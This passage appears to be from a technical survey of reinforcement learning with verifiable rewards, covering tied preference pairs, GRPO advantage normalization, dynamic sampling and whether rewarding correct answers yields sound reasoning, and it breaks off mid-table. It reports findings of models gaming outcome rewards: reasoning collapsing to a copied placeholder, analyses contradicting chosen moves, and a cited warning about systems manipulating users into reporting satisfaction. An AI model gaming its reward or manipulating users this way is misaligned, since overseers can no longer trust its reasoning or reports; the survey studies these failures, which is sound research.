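A person comparing two correct answers may have no preference, but the Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie. If people chose at random, each answer would win half the time and a reward model would learn equal scores. But people who are forced to choose may go by length or style instead. Suppose they pick the longer of two equally correct answers 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices by scoring the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model adds this gap to the same score it uses for correctness.

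Statisticians have long had versions of the model that allow ties. Davidson's version, from 1970, writes λ for exp r, the exponential of a response's score, and gives:

P(y₁ wins) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + 2ν√(λ₁λ₂))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λ₁λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + 2ν√(λ₁λ₂))

The parameter ν controls how common ties are, and setting ν = 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model. With ν = 1, two responses with equal scores tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. If their scores differ by 3, the better response wins about 67% of comparisons, ties 30% and loses 3%.

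Developers have often discarded near-ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from that year. Meta's Llama 3 team dropped pairs of similar responses, and the developers of Qwen2 paired only the best and worst of several responses. Both teams used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

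Chen and colleagues tested the effect of keeping near-ties in the training data. For their translation experiments, a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence and an automatic metric scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair. The two closest in score formed a tied pair, with the slightly better one labeled the winner. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made performance worse in both translation and summarization. When Chen and colleagues labeled the same pairs as ties and used Davidson's model or a similar one by Rao and Kupper, performance didn't drop in this way.

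Labeling two responses as a tie pushes their relative probability back towards its value in the starting model, much as the drift penalty does for responses with equal scores. The label can stop training from treating a trivial difference as a real preference, but it can't make sound reasoning more likely.

### Discarding tied groups and choosing better prompts

The simplest remedy in RLVR is to replace groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does this through *dynamic sampling*. It generates 16 responses per prompt, discards the uniform groups, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. Without this step, uniform groups leave fewer useful prompts in each batch and make the update noisier.

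The DAPO team added dynamic sampling as the last of five changes to GRPO, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 42 to 50. The order of the changes may matter, so the result doesn't show how much dynamic sampling would help on its own. The team argues that the extra sampling doesn't necessarily slow training, because the time to generate a batch usually depends on its longest responses.

The benefits were smaller in other tests. In one by He and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with groups of eight responses scored 65.0% on MATH with plain GRPO, 67.1% when unanimous groups were discarded without replacement, and 68.3% with dynamic sampling, which generated 1.8 times as many responses. The difference between the last two results is smaller than the reported variation between runs. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic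 sampling increased the resources needed for training without improving accuracy.

Dynamic sampling also gets no training signal from the groups it discards. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, DAPO discards most groups from very hard and very easy prompts, which narrows training to problems of medium difficulty. A prompt that the model solves 5% of the time may need far more than eight attempts before one succeeds. *Reinforce-Ada* therefore adjusts the number of samples for each prompt.

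Raising the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model samples tokens, can also produce a mixed group by making responses more varied. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the temperature according to each prompt's history and reports better average accuracy. But a higher temperature doesn't always help. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models only on problems that the models had solved in all eight attempts. Raising the temperature improved the smaller model's average score over eight benchmarks from 28.9 to 29.7 but lowered the larger model's from 38.7 to 38.1.

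Trainers can also predict which prompts will produce mixed groups. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, propose a method called Aperture that looks for prompts the model is about to start solving. They first train a copy of the model on 512 prompts for a short time. Then they try every prompt in the full pool four times with the original model and four times with the trained copy. Each prompt's score is:

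score = P(mixed group after short training) × fall in P(all responses wrong)

The score is zero if the success rate does not rise. With groups of eight, a prompt whose success rate rises from 5% to 20% scores 0.41. One whose rate rises from 55% to 92% scores only 0.001, because its groups were rarely all wrong at first and will soon be all correct. Aperture samples high-scoring prompts more often but can still select any prompt.

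Ellison and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 17,400 mathematics problems, and averaged three runs of each method:

| Method | Accuracy, 1.7B | Mixed groups, 1.7B | Accuracy, 4B | Mixed groups, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with uniform sampling | 37.7% | 45.8% | 48.1% | 53.4% |
| Dynamic sampling | 38.5% | 47.1% | 48.7% | 54.8% |
| Aperture | 39.5% | 60.7% | 49.7% | 67.2% |
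| Both | 40.1% | 62.8% | 50.2% | 68.9% |

Aperture's preparation generated 14.7% as many responses as the main run. A large increase in mixed groups raised accuracy by less than two percentage points. Prompt selection focuses computation on problems where the checker gives responses different scores, but it adds no new way to compare two correct responses.

### Giving tied groups an artificial advantage

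When all the responses in a group succeed or all fail, the shared result still suggests how well the model handles that prompt. GRPO loses this information because it compares each response only with the others in its group. Several methods restore it by giving responses in all-correct groups a positive advantage and those in all-wrong groups a negative one.

The policy gradient shows what these methods can gain. If p is the chance of a correct answer to the prompt, then:

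average of ∇ log π over correct responses = ∇p / p

average of ∇ log π over wrong responses = −∇p / (1 − p)

Making sampled correct responses more likely therefore raises p on average, as does making sampled wrong ones less likely. If every possible response is correct or every one is wrong, ∇p is zero, so neither change raises p and the update only reflects which responses the model happened to produce. In an all-correct group containing A and B, equal advantages make the false steps in B more likely along with the sound steps in A.

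*BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) compares tied responses with earlier results on similar prompts. It blends the group's mean and variance with historical values, and gives the history more weight when those values are more certain. Suppose similar prompts had a success rate of 60% and the history gets a weight of 0.8. For an all-correct group, the baseline is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68. The standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.24) ≈ 0.44, so each response has an advantage of about +0.73. An all-wrong group would have a baseline of 0.48 and advantages of about −1.10.

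With BV-Blend, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.7% on mathematics tests, compared with 45.5% with GRPO. BV-Blend also changes the advantages in mixed groups, so this gain cannot be attributed to unanimous groups alone.

*No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) introduces RL-ZVP, which rewards all-correct groups and penalizes all-wrong ones. The size of the reward or penalty for each token depends on *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates that probability on one. Mixed groups keep their usual GRPO advantages. Le and colleagues report accuracy up to 8.61 percentage points higher than with GRPO.

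*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) tested RL-ZVP on top of a stronger version of GRPO that also replays earlier prompts. The gains were only 0.1 to 0.3 points across two models and three kinds of task, so much of the benefit may depend on the baseline. Entropy can direct larger updates to places where the model was uncertain, but it doesn't measure whether a step is correct, and a model can write a wrong step such as "25% of 40 is 15" with great confidence.

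When every response in a group gets the same score, He et al. add artificial scores that have no text attached and affect only the mean and standard deviation. An all-correct group receives scores below 1, which puts its real responses above the mean. An all-wrong group receives small positive scores, which puts its real responses below the mean. Adding a single 0.5 to eight scores of 1 gives each real response an advantage of about +0.35. Adding a single 0 instead would give the same result, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size.

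In five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method raised accuracy on MATH from 58.6% to 67.2%. Applying it only to all-wrong groups gave 63.2%, and applying it only to all-correct groups gave 60.8%, a gain not much larger than the variation between runs. The GRPO baseline was weak on GSM8K, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.3% before training, 65.3% after GRPO and 69.7% after GRPO with artificial scores. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from limiting damage that the training caused.

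Yang and colleagues tested a similar method on their all-correct problems and found that it could do harm. They also tried adding wrong responses with real text. In one version, they changed only the final answer of a correct response. In another, they asked the model to write a whole incorrect solution and put two such solutions in each group of eight. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks:

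| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Three artificial scores of 0 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Correct reasoning with a changed answer | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Whole incorrect solutions | 31.5 | 41.2 |

With the 4-billion-parameter model, artificial zeros gave worse results than GRPO, however many Yang and colleagues tried. They conclude that a larger advantage doesn't help unless it distinguishes one response from another. Changing only the answer also did badly, which makes sense because GRPO then penalizes all the reasoning that led to the correct answer. When the whole solution is incorrect, training has actual mistakes to discourage. But the model writes these solutions on request, so their mistakes may differ from those it would otherwise make. The correct responses in the group also still tie with one another.

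### How a tiny tie-breaker becomes a full-sized signal

A developer could break ties among correct responses with a small extra score, such as a rating of the reasoning. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the size of that score doesn't matter in an otherwise tied group. Suppose half the responses score 1.00 and half score 1.01. The mean is 1.005 and every score is 0.005 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.005. The advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half the responses were wrong and half were right.

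In general, let each correct response score 1 + εqᵢ, where qᵢ is its rating and ε is the weight that the developer gives to ratings. The advantage is then:

Aᵢ = [εqᵢ − ε × mean(q)] / [ε × std(q)] = [qᵢ − mean(q)] / std(q)

The weight ε cancels, so making it smaller doesn't make the tie-breaker less important. Some implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this has little effect unless the constant is about as large as the differences between scores.

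The tie-breaker has much less effect in groups that mix correct and wrong responses. Suppose four wrong responses score 0, two correct ones score 1.00 and two score 1.01. The correct responses receive advantages of about +0.99 and +1.01, a difference of 0.02. When all the responses are correct, the same tie-breaker produces a difference of 2, which is 100 times as large. If the model solves a prompt 95% of the time, all the responses are correct in about two-thirds of its groups of eight, and the tie-breaker alone determines the advantages in those groups.

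Ties are dangerous in GRPO if the ratings are noisy. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the measured gap between a response's score and the group's mean as the true gap plus a noise term. When responses are equally good, only the noise remains, and dividing by the standard deviation scales it up to the size of a real difference in quality. Independent errors make training less stable but tend to average out over many groups, unlike a consistent bias such as a slight preference for longer answers.

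*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes this problem in a language model that recommends items. The reward for an item was the share of people who had named it. In an example with 40 people, if only one response in a group included an item, that response received the same advantage whether one person or all 40 had named the item. In one run, the model's measured drift from its starting behaviour rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A run with a different model and a control on length remained stable, so the paper treats this amplification of small rewards as a worst case. Its final method uses rewards of 0 or 1, which limits the amplification because the standard deviation of such rewards in a mixed group of eight is always between 0.33 and 0.5.

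Without the division, scores of 1.00 and 1.01 give advantages of −0.005 and +0.005, compared with −0.5 and +0.5 for an evenly split group of right and wrong answers. The tie-breaker then has a hundredth of the effect of correctness, in proportion to its size, and the developer can adjust that effect by changing ε. Noise and any useful information in the ratings both shrink by the same factor. Ellison and colleagues note that exact ties still have zero advantage.

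A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which worked in the recommendation experiments. If many groups contain both correct and incorrect responses, the batch's standard deviation is large, so small differences stay small. But if nearly every group is all correct, the batch's standard deviation is also tiny, and dividing by it can amplify the tie-breaker to full strength again.

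## Whether rewarding correct answers produces sound reasoning

An answer checker scores only the final answer, but sound reasoning usually reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Rewarding correct answers should therefore favour sound reasoning on average. Some experiments support this argument, but in others accuracy rose while the written reasoning got worse.

### The argument from averages

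Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned the argument into a theorem about GRPO. They call reasoning correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let a be the chance that a response with sound reasoning gives the right answer, b the same chance for unsound reasoning, and p the share of responses with sound reasoning. In a large group with scores of 0 and 1, the average advantages are:

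sound reasoning: (1 − p)(a − b)/σ

unsound reasoning: −p(a − b)/σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If a is greater than b, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and unsound reasoning has a negative one, even without any information about the individual steps.

Suppose a is 0.9, b is 0.3 and 40% of responses are sound. Out of 100 responses, 54 are correct, so the mean score is 0.54 and the standard deviation is about 0.50:

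| Reasoning | Correct answers (advantage +0.92 each) | Wrong answers (advantage −1.08 each) | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (40 responses) | 36 | 4 | +0.72 |
| Unsound (60 responses) | 18 | 42 | −0.48 |

Responses with unsound reasoning do badly on average because most of them get the wrong answer. But the 18 that get the right answer by luck each receive +0.92, the same as a sound response, and they make up a third of all rewarded responses. A response with a correct final answer but unsound reasoning is called a *flawed positive*.

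Wen and colleagues expect the share of sound reasoning to keep growing during training, with a rising and b falling, but their theorem gives only the direction of an update. GRPO also raises the probability of lucky unsound responses relative to unlucky ones, which pushes b up. If training can adjust each response to a single prompt separately, the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty gives the eventual share of sound reasoning. With a weak penalty, the wrong responses almost disappear, while the correct ones, 36 sound and 18 lucky, keep their ratio of two to one. The share of sound reasoning therefore rises from 40% to about 67% and then stops.

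The two errors in response B of the shirt problem cancel out only for particular prices, so training on varied problems can discourage them, but only if the model applies what it learns from one problem to others.

### When a sound step doesn't pay

The argument weakens as b approaches a. On a yes-or-no question, a guess is right half the time, and some problems have shortcuts that work nearly as well as a full solution. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the average advantages in the example shrink to +0.16 and −0.11, and 57% of the rewarded responses are unsound. If a shortcut works as often as sound reasoning, training does not reinforce one over the other. The theorem does not cover tied groups, where every advantage is zero. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training may reinforce a model's biases when they happen to produce right answers.

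Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, applied the same reasoning to single steps. Their simplified language model already has a set of basic operations and has to learn which one to use at each step, while a checker sees only the final output. Whether training favours an operation depends on one ratio:

ρ = P(correct answer if the model chooses this operation) / P(correct answer if it chooses another)

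On average, training makes an operation more likely if its ratio ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. Barzilai and colleagues proved that training finds the right sequence if, at every step, the right operation's ratio exceeds 1 by some fixed margin and every wrong operation's ratio is below 1. The number of updates needed then grows with the square of the number of steps.

The margin depends on how much mistakes lower the chance of a correct answer. If each wrong step halves that chance, the right operation has a ratio of at least 2, however long the solution is. The margin can be tiny in a puzzle where the model has to multiply a hidden selection from a list of numbers, each 1 or −1. Every wrong selection gives the right product half the time, so one right choice helps only if all the others are right too. For a list of 20 numbers and a model that starts by choosing at random,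 the margin is about 1 in 524,000. Barzilai and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because wrong steps usually do lower the chance of a correct answer.

They also constructed a tiny problem in which the starting model decides what training teaches. The prompt is 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits, each 1 or 2. The checker always accepts "1, 1". It accepts "2, 2" only if the prompt was 1, and it rejects mixed pairs. Let q be the chance that the model writes 1 at either step. Then:

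P(success after writing 1 first) = q

P(success after writing 2 first) = (1 − q)/2

Writing 1 first is better only if q is above 1/3. A model with q = 0.2 succeeds 20% of the time after a 1 and 40% of the time after a 2, so training steers it towards "2, 2" and its success rate settles at 50%. A model that starts with q = 0.5 learns "1, 1" and reaches 100%. Training steers the weaker model away from the right first step because the model too rarely follows it with the right second one. The proof covers only training on successful responses with no drift penalty, and it shows that this failure is possible, not how common it is.

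### Counting only well-reasoned answers

Wen and colleagues also tested their theory on real models, in response to a debate about Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem is correct. RLVR reliably raises Pass@1, but several research groups had found that the original model catches up with the trained one, and sometimes overtakes it, when both get many attempts. Some researchers concluded that RLVR only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the original model's successes in later attempts were lucky.

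With G sampled responses, n of them correct, the usual estimate is:

Pass@K = 1 − C(G − n, K) / C(G, K)

C(G, K) is the number of ways to choose K items out of G. Their alternative measure, *CoT-Pass@K*, uses the same formula but counts a response in n only if its reasoning (or "chain of thought") is also correct. In the shirt problem, A and B have correct answers, but only A's reasoning is sound. Pass@2 is therefore 1 − 1/6, or 83%, while CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

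Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with the version that the DAPO team had trained with RLVR. There were too many long solutions for people to check, so an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each one several times. They reported results under three rules for accepting a solution, which required at least one, most or all of its judgments to be favourable.

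On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the original model caught up with the trained model on Pass@K but stayed clearly behind on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. AIME 2025 is the better test because it took place after Qwen2.5's training data ended. The gains were much smaller on the easier MATH-500 and AMC23 problems, where the original model could already produce sound solutions within a few attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems and free-form answers, the trained model showed no improvement.

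Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand and found them fairly reliable. But the judge is itself a reasoning model and may be biased toward the fuller style that RLVR encourages. Their definition of correct reasoning requires completeness, so a model could also score better by writing out steps it previously left implicit.

They then repeated the DAPO training and tracked the share of correct answers that had correct reasoning, which rose from the start. CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved noticeably within the first 20 training steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. This is expected late in training, when the responses in many groups all receive the same reward and so provide no training signal.

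### An early test with human readers

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues studied this question before RLVR became popular, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind on GSM8K and measured two kinds of error. *Answer error* is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. *Reasoning error* is the share of correct answers whose reasoning contains at least one mistake. Human readers judged the reasoning on 200 problems per model.

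Their outcome-based method was simpler than GRPO. The model wrote many solutions, and the team trained it to imitate ones with correct answers, then repeated the cycle. They compared this with training on solutions written by people, and with a combination of the two:

| Training | Answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then outcome-based training | 20.2% | 12.1% |
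| Five example solutions in the prompt, then outcome-based training | 23.5% | 19.8% |

The model that had seen only five worked examples was nearly as accurate as the one trained on thousands of human solutions, but more of its correct answers came from flawed reasoning. Outcome-based training improved the answers of the model that started from human solutions, and the small rise in its reasoning error was not statistically significant. These results give no clear sign that rewarding answers damaged good reasoning, but they do show that it can leave bad reasoning in place.

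One flawed solution correctly calculated that a man who uses 6 face masks a day needs 12 for two days, but its explanation included the nonsensical statement that "there are 2 days in a day". The answer was still correct because it depended only on the arithmetic.

Uesato and colleagues also used the same answer labels to train a separate model to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end correctly. Its predictions matched people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time but the actual outcomes only 77% of the time, probably because recognizing a bad step is easier than working out the final answer in advance. Errors usually lead to wrong answers, so a model trained on many solutions learns to predict failure after an error, even in a solution that happens to reach the right answer.

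The team then used this model's scores to choose which solutions to imitate. When training started from five examples, reasoning error fell to 5.5%, compared with 12.4% when they selected solutions by final answer alone. In both cases the scoring model also picked the final solution from 96 attempts, which itself lowers reasoning error. Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics is a favourable case. In other areas, bad conduct can raise the score, as when a system manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

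### Chess analysis that an engine can check

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses chess, where an engine can check both the chosen move and many of the claims in the analysis behind it without a human or AI judge.

The researchers first trained models to imitate 10,000 analyses generated from the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Each analysis covered three candidate moves. For each move, it included whether the move captured a piece or gave check, how play might continue, who stood better and the player's chance of winning. The final choice was the move with the highest chance of winning. The models learned a fixed format from these examples, so a simple program could extract each claim from their output.

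Kim and colleagues continued training in two ways. Outcome-only GRPO rewarded the final move, using a network's estimate of the player's chance of winning after it. *Verifiable process supervision* kept this reward and added one for the analysis:

total reward = format reward + move reward + λ Σ wₖrₖ

Each rₖ is a score between 0 and 1 for one type of claim. For example, a stated win rate gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure, and none if it is missing or more than 10 points off. The weights wₖ add up to 1 and shift during training towards the types of claim the model still gets wrong. The models soon learned to recognize checks, so the weight on checks fell from 14% to about 5%, while the weight on predicting the next moves rose to 24%.

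The table shows the results on new positions. *Win-rate error* is the average gap between the model's figures and the engine's, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Consistency* is how often the model played the move it rated highest in its own analysis.

| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.961 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only GRPO | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.721 |
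| Qwen3-8B, process supervision | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation only | 0.215 | 0.346 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, outcome-only GRPO | 0.541 | 0.732 | 0.312 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, process supervision | 0.545 | 0.286 | 0.985 |

Outcome-only training more than doubled both models' accuracy but made their analysis worse. The Llama-based model's analysis contradicted its own win rates in nearly 70% of positions. Adding rewards for the claims preserved the accuracy gain and made the analysis better than it was before reinforcement learning. These rewards lengthened a training step only from about 610 seconds to about 630, because Kim and colleagues had run the engine in advance.

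Smaller models deteriorated further. After outcome-only training, Qwen3-4B found the best move 54.6% of the time, but its win-rate error was 1.0 and its consistency was 0. Kim and colleagues score a missing win rate as the largest possible error, so this model had almost certainly stopped stating win rates. Part of the measured decline therefore comes from missing win rates rather than false statements. Outcome-only training also improved some skills. Qwen3-8B's accuracy at recognizing checks rose from 65% to 94%, but its accuracy on captures fell from 40% to 22%.

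Process supervision naturally does well on the claims it rewards, so two further tests matter. Kim and colleagues asked three AI judges to rate analyses from equally accurate Qwen3-8B models on a scale of 1 to 5. Process supervision averaged 3.4 and outcome-only GRPO 2.6, although the outcome-only model had not first learned the structured format. The researchers also altered the written win rates so that a different move ranked highest. The final move changed in 94% of positions for the process-supervised model and 42% for the outcome-only model, which shows that the process-supervised model used the rewarded analysis to choose its move.

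### The same experiment with arithmetic

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on GSM8K with two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and its base version, which has not had post-training. A program checked whether each calculation in the reasoning was right and whether the final answer matched the reasoning's conclusion:

| Model and training | Correct answers | Correct calculations | Answer matches reasoning |
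|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, imitation only | 0.446 | 0.638 | 0.821 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, outcome-only GRPO | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, process supervision | 0.763 | 0.905 | 0.889 |
| Base version, imitation only | 0.528 | 0.669 | 0.851 |
| Base version, outcome-only GRPO | 0.721 | 0.618 | 0.731 |
| Base version, process supervision | 0.722 | 0.974 | 0.958 |

Outcome-only training made the answer less likely to match the reasoning in both Qwen3-0.6B and its base version. Calculations became slightly more accurate in Qwen3-0.6B and less accurate in the base version. The claim in the paper's abstract that outcome-only training degrades calculations is therefore true only of the base version.

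Kim and colleagues also tried each process reward separately on Qwen3-0.6B. Rewarding only the match between answer and reasoning raised the share of correct calculations to 0.863, well above the result of outcome-only training. If the answer has to follow from the reasoning, the model can reliably get the answer right only by calculating correctly. Rewarding only the calculations raised their accuracy to 0.906 but left the match at 0.817.

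### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Reasoning can be correct and still have no influence on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) proposed two measures of how reasoning relates to the answer.

*Causal importance* measures how much the model's answer depends on its reasoning. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning off after k of its T tokens, make the model answer at once, and record pₖ, the probability it gives to its original answer. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the full reasoning:

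causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. If the model gives its answer a 95% probability before it starts to reason, and that probability stays the same throughout, causal importance is 0.

*Sufficiency* measures whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the text and ask another language model to follow the reasoning twice, once with the question and once without it. Sufficiency is 1 if the two attempts give the same answer and 0 if they don't.

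Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles that includes geometry, word sorting and small Sudokus. Causal importance fell in 19 tasks and sufficiency in 17. In 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which means the model had largely settled on its answer before reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only in tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

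On a task that asks for a series of changes to a grid of numbers, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. A Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here" as its reasoning, a placeholder it had copied from its instructions.

Yu and colleagues suspected that such tasks didn't require written reasoning, so they trained the model again to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, direct answering did about as well or slightly better. On the other tasks, reasoning gave an advantage of about 18 percentage points. So reasoning tended to fade where it contributed little to the score.

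Neither causal importance nor sufficiency tests whether the reasoning is true. Response B to the shirt problem could score highly on both, because the model might well depend on the response's false lines to reach its answer, and a reader could easily recover the answer from those lines.

The first remedy Yu and colleagues tried was to show the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero and collected step-by-step explanations from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The figures below are approximate values at the end of training:

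| Expert explanations | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose from about 30% with no explanations to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The explanations supplied information about how to solve the tasks as well as a style to imitate.

Their other remedy, which needs no expert, adds a reward for either causal importance or sufficiency to the outcome reward. Rewarding one generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could earn the sufficiency reward by repeating the question in its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also tested a stricter version that deletes any restatement of the question, and the scores still rose. On tasks the model could hardly solve, the extra rewards didn't reliably improve accuracy, since they carry no information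 about how to find the answer.

### Hard problems where lucky answers teach little

If flawed positives are common on a problem, training on them may not help the model solve it. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied mathematics problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model produced at least one correct answer during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time afterward.

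| Share of the hard problems | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| Never answered correctly | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |

The percentages don't add up to 100 because Chen and colleagues counted a problem as unlearnable or learned only if three separate training runs agreed.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a shortage of correct responses explained the gap between the two kinds of problem. They reused earlier successes so that every problem had exactly one correct response in each group of eight, but the gap remained. Loosening the clipping, removing the drift penalty, sampling groups of 64 and training on correct solutions from another source didn't close it either.

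They then asked GPT-5-mini to rate the reasoning behind correct answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B. From the start, it gave lower scores on unlearnable problems. During training, the reasoning improved on the problems the model learned but stayed poor on many of the unlearnable ones. One problem asked for the volume of a three-dimensional region. The model described the region as a flat square, calculated an area of 256 and multiplied it by an unexplained 1/8. This gave the right answer, 32, so rewarding the response would reinforce a derivation that teaches the model nothing about volumes.

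The updates from correct responses to these problems also had little similarity in direction to the updates from other problems, so progress on other problems didn't carry over. The argument from averages needs this kind of generalization to remove flawed positives. Chen and colleagues studied only small and medium-sized models on mathematics, and their 10% threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the internal activity of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. Across 13 versions saved during RLVR, the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the errors became no easier to detect. Clear differences between early and late versions appeared at the final answer but hardly at all in the reasoning steps.

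This suggests that training changed how the model chose its answers more than how it represented mistakes. The test is limited, though, because accuracy improved by only 3.3 percentage points and the model was first saved after 200 training steps. In a different training run, Wen and colleagues saw much of their improvement within 20 steps.

### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they define sound reasoning differently. Wen and colleagues require accuracy and completeness, Kim and colleagues check particular claims, and Yu and colleagues measure the link between reasoning and answer without checking whether either is true. The same training run can therefore improve a model by one standard and worsen it by another. Qwen3-0.6B's calculations, for example, became slightly more accurate while its answers matched them less often.

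The effect of outcome-only training also depends on the task, even for a single model. It weakened Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning on many puzzles, but on the hardest level of MATH it raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. A small model can sometimes answer a puzzle directly, but it can rarely solve a competition problem without working through it. Guessing rarely works on AIME problems, because their answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and Wen and colleagues found their clearest gains on this kind of problem. In chess, a model can learn to recognize a good move from the position without estimating win rates correctly, so outcome training does little to keep those estimates accurate.

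Starting with good reasoning helps, but training can still erode it. Yu and colleagues found that reasoning that was clear before training on a task tended to be clear afterwards, and that a few dozen expert explanations made a large difference. The chess models also started with orderly analysis, in which the chosen move matched the stated win rates more than 96% of the time, but outcome-only training still eroded it. The results probably differ because o3-mini's explanations showed how to compute the answer, while the chess models had learned to write win rates that were off by more than 30 percentage points on average. Reasoning that inaccurate is a poor guide to the best move, so a model can score better by ignoring it.

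Training seems to damage the reasoning of larger models less. In the chess experiments, win-rate error passed 0.90 after 80 steps for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 100 steps for the 4-billion model and 200 steps for the 8-billion model. Kim and colleagues report a much lower error of 0.452 as the 8-billion model's main result, so the measured damage also depends on when training stops. Among Yu and colleagues' models, the smallest had the weakest reasoning after training, while the 7-billion-parameter model generally improved in sufficiency.

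The effect of model size is hard to separate from the other differences, though. The most favourable result comes from a single 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, and the least favourable come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer on chess and puzzles. Nobody has run the chess experiment at 32 billion parameters, or measured CoT-Pass@K across models of different sizes trained the same way. None of these studies tested outcome-only training on a leading commercial reasoning model, which would start out much better and receive much more reinforcement learning.

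## What it means for a step to deserve credit, and how resampling measures it

Training on final answers alone gives every step of a response the same credit. To do better, a developer first has to decide what makes a step deserve credit. There are at least four possible standards:

- *Step correctness* is whether a step is true and follows from what came before.
- *Step value* is the chance of reaching a correct final answer when the model continues from that step.
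- *Step progress* is the change in value that the step brings about.
- *Necessity* is whether the result fails without the step.

Only correctness concerns the reasoning itself. Value and progress depend on the final answer and on the model, since a strong model often still reaches the right answer after a mistake that would lead a weak model to a wrong one.

The shirt problem ($40 less 25%, then less a $5 coupon, which leaves $25) shows how far the four can diverge. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving the problem when it starts. The values below are illustrative:

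| Step | Correct? | Value before and after | Progress | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
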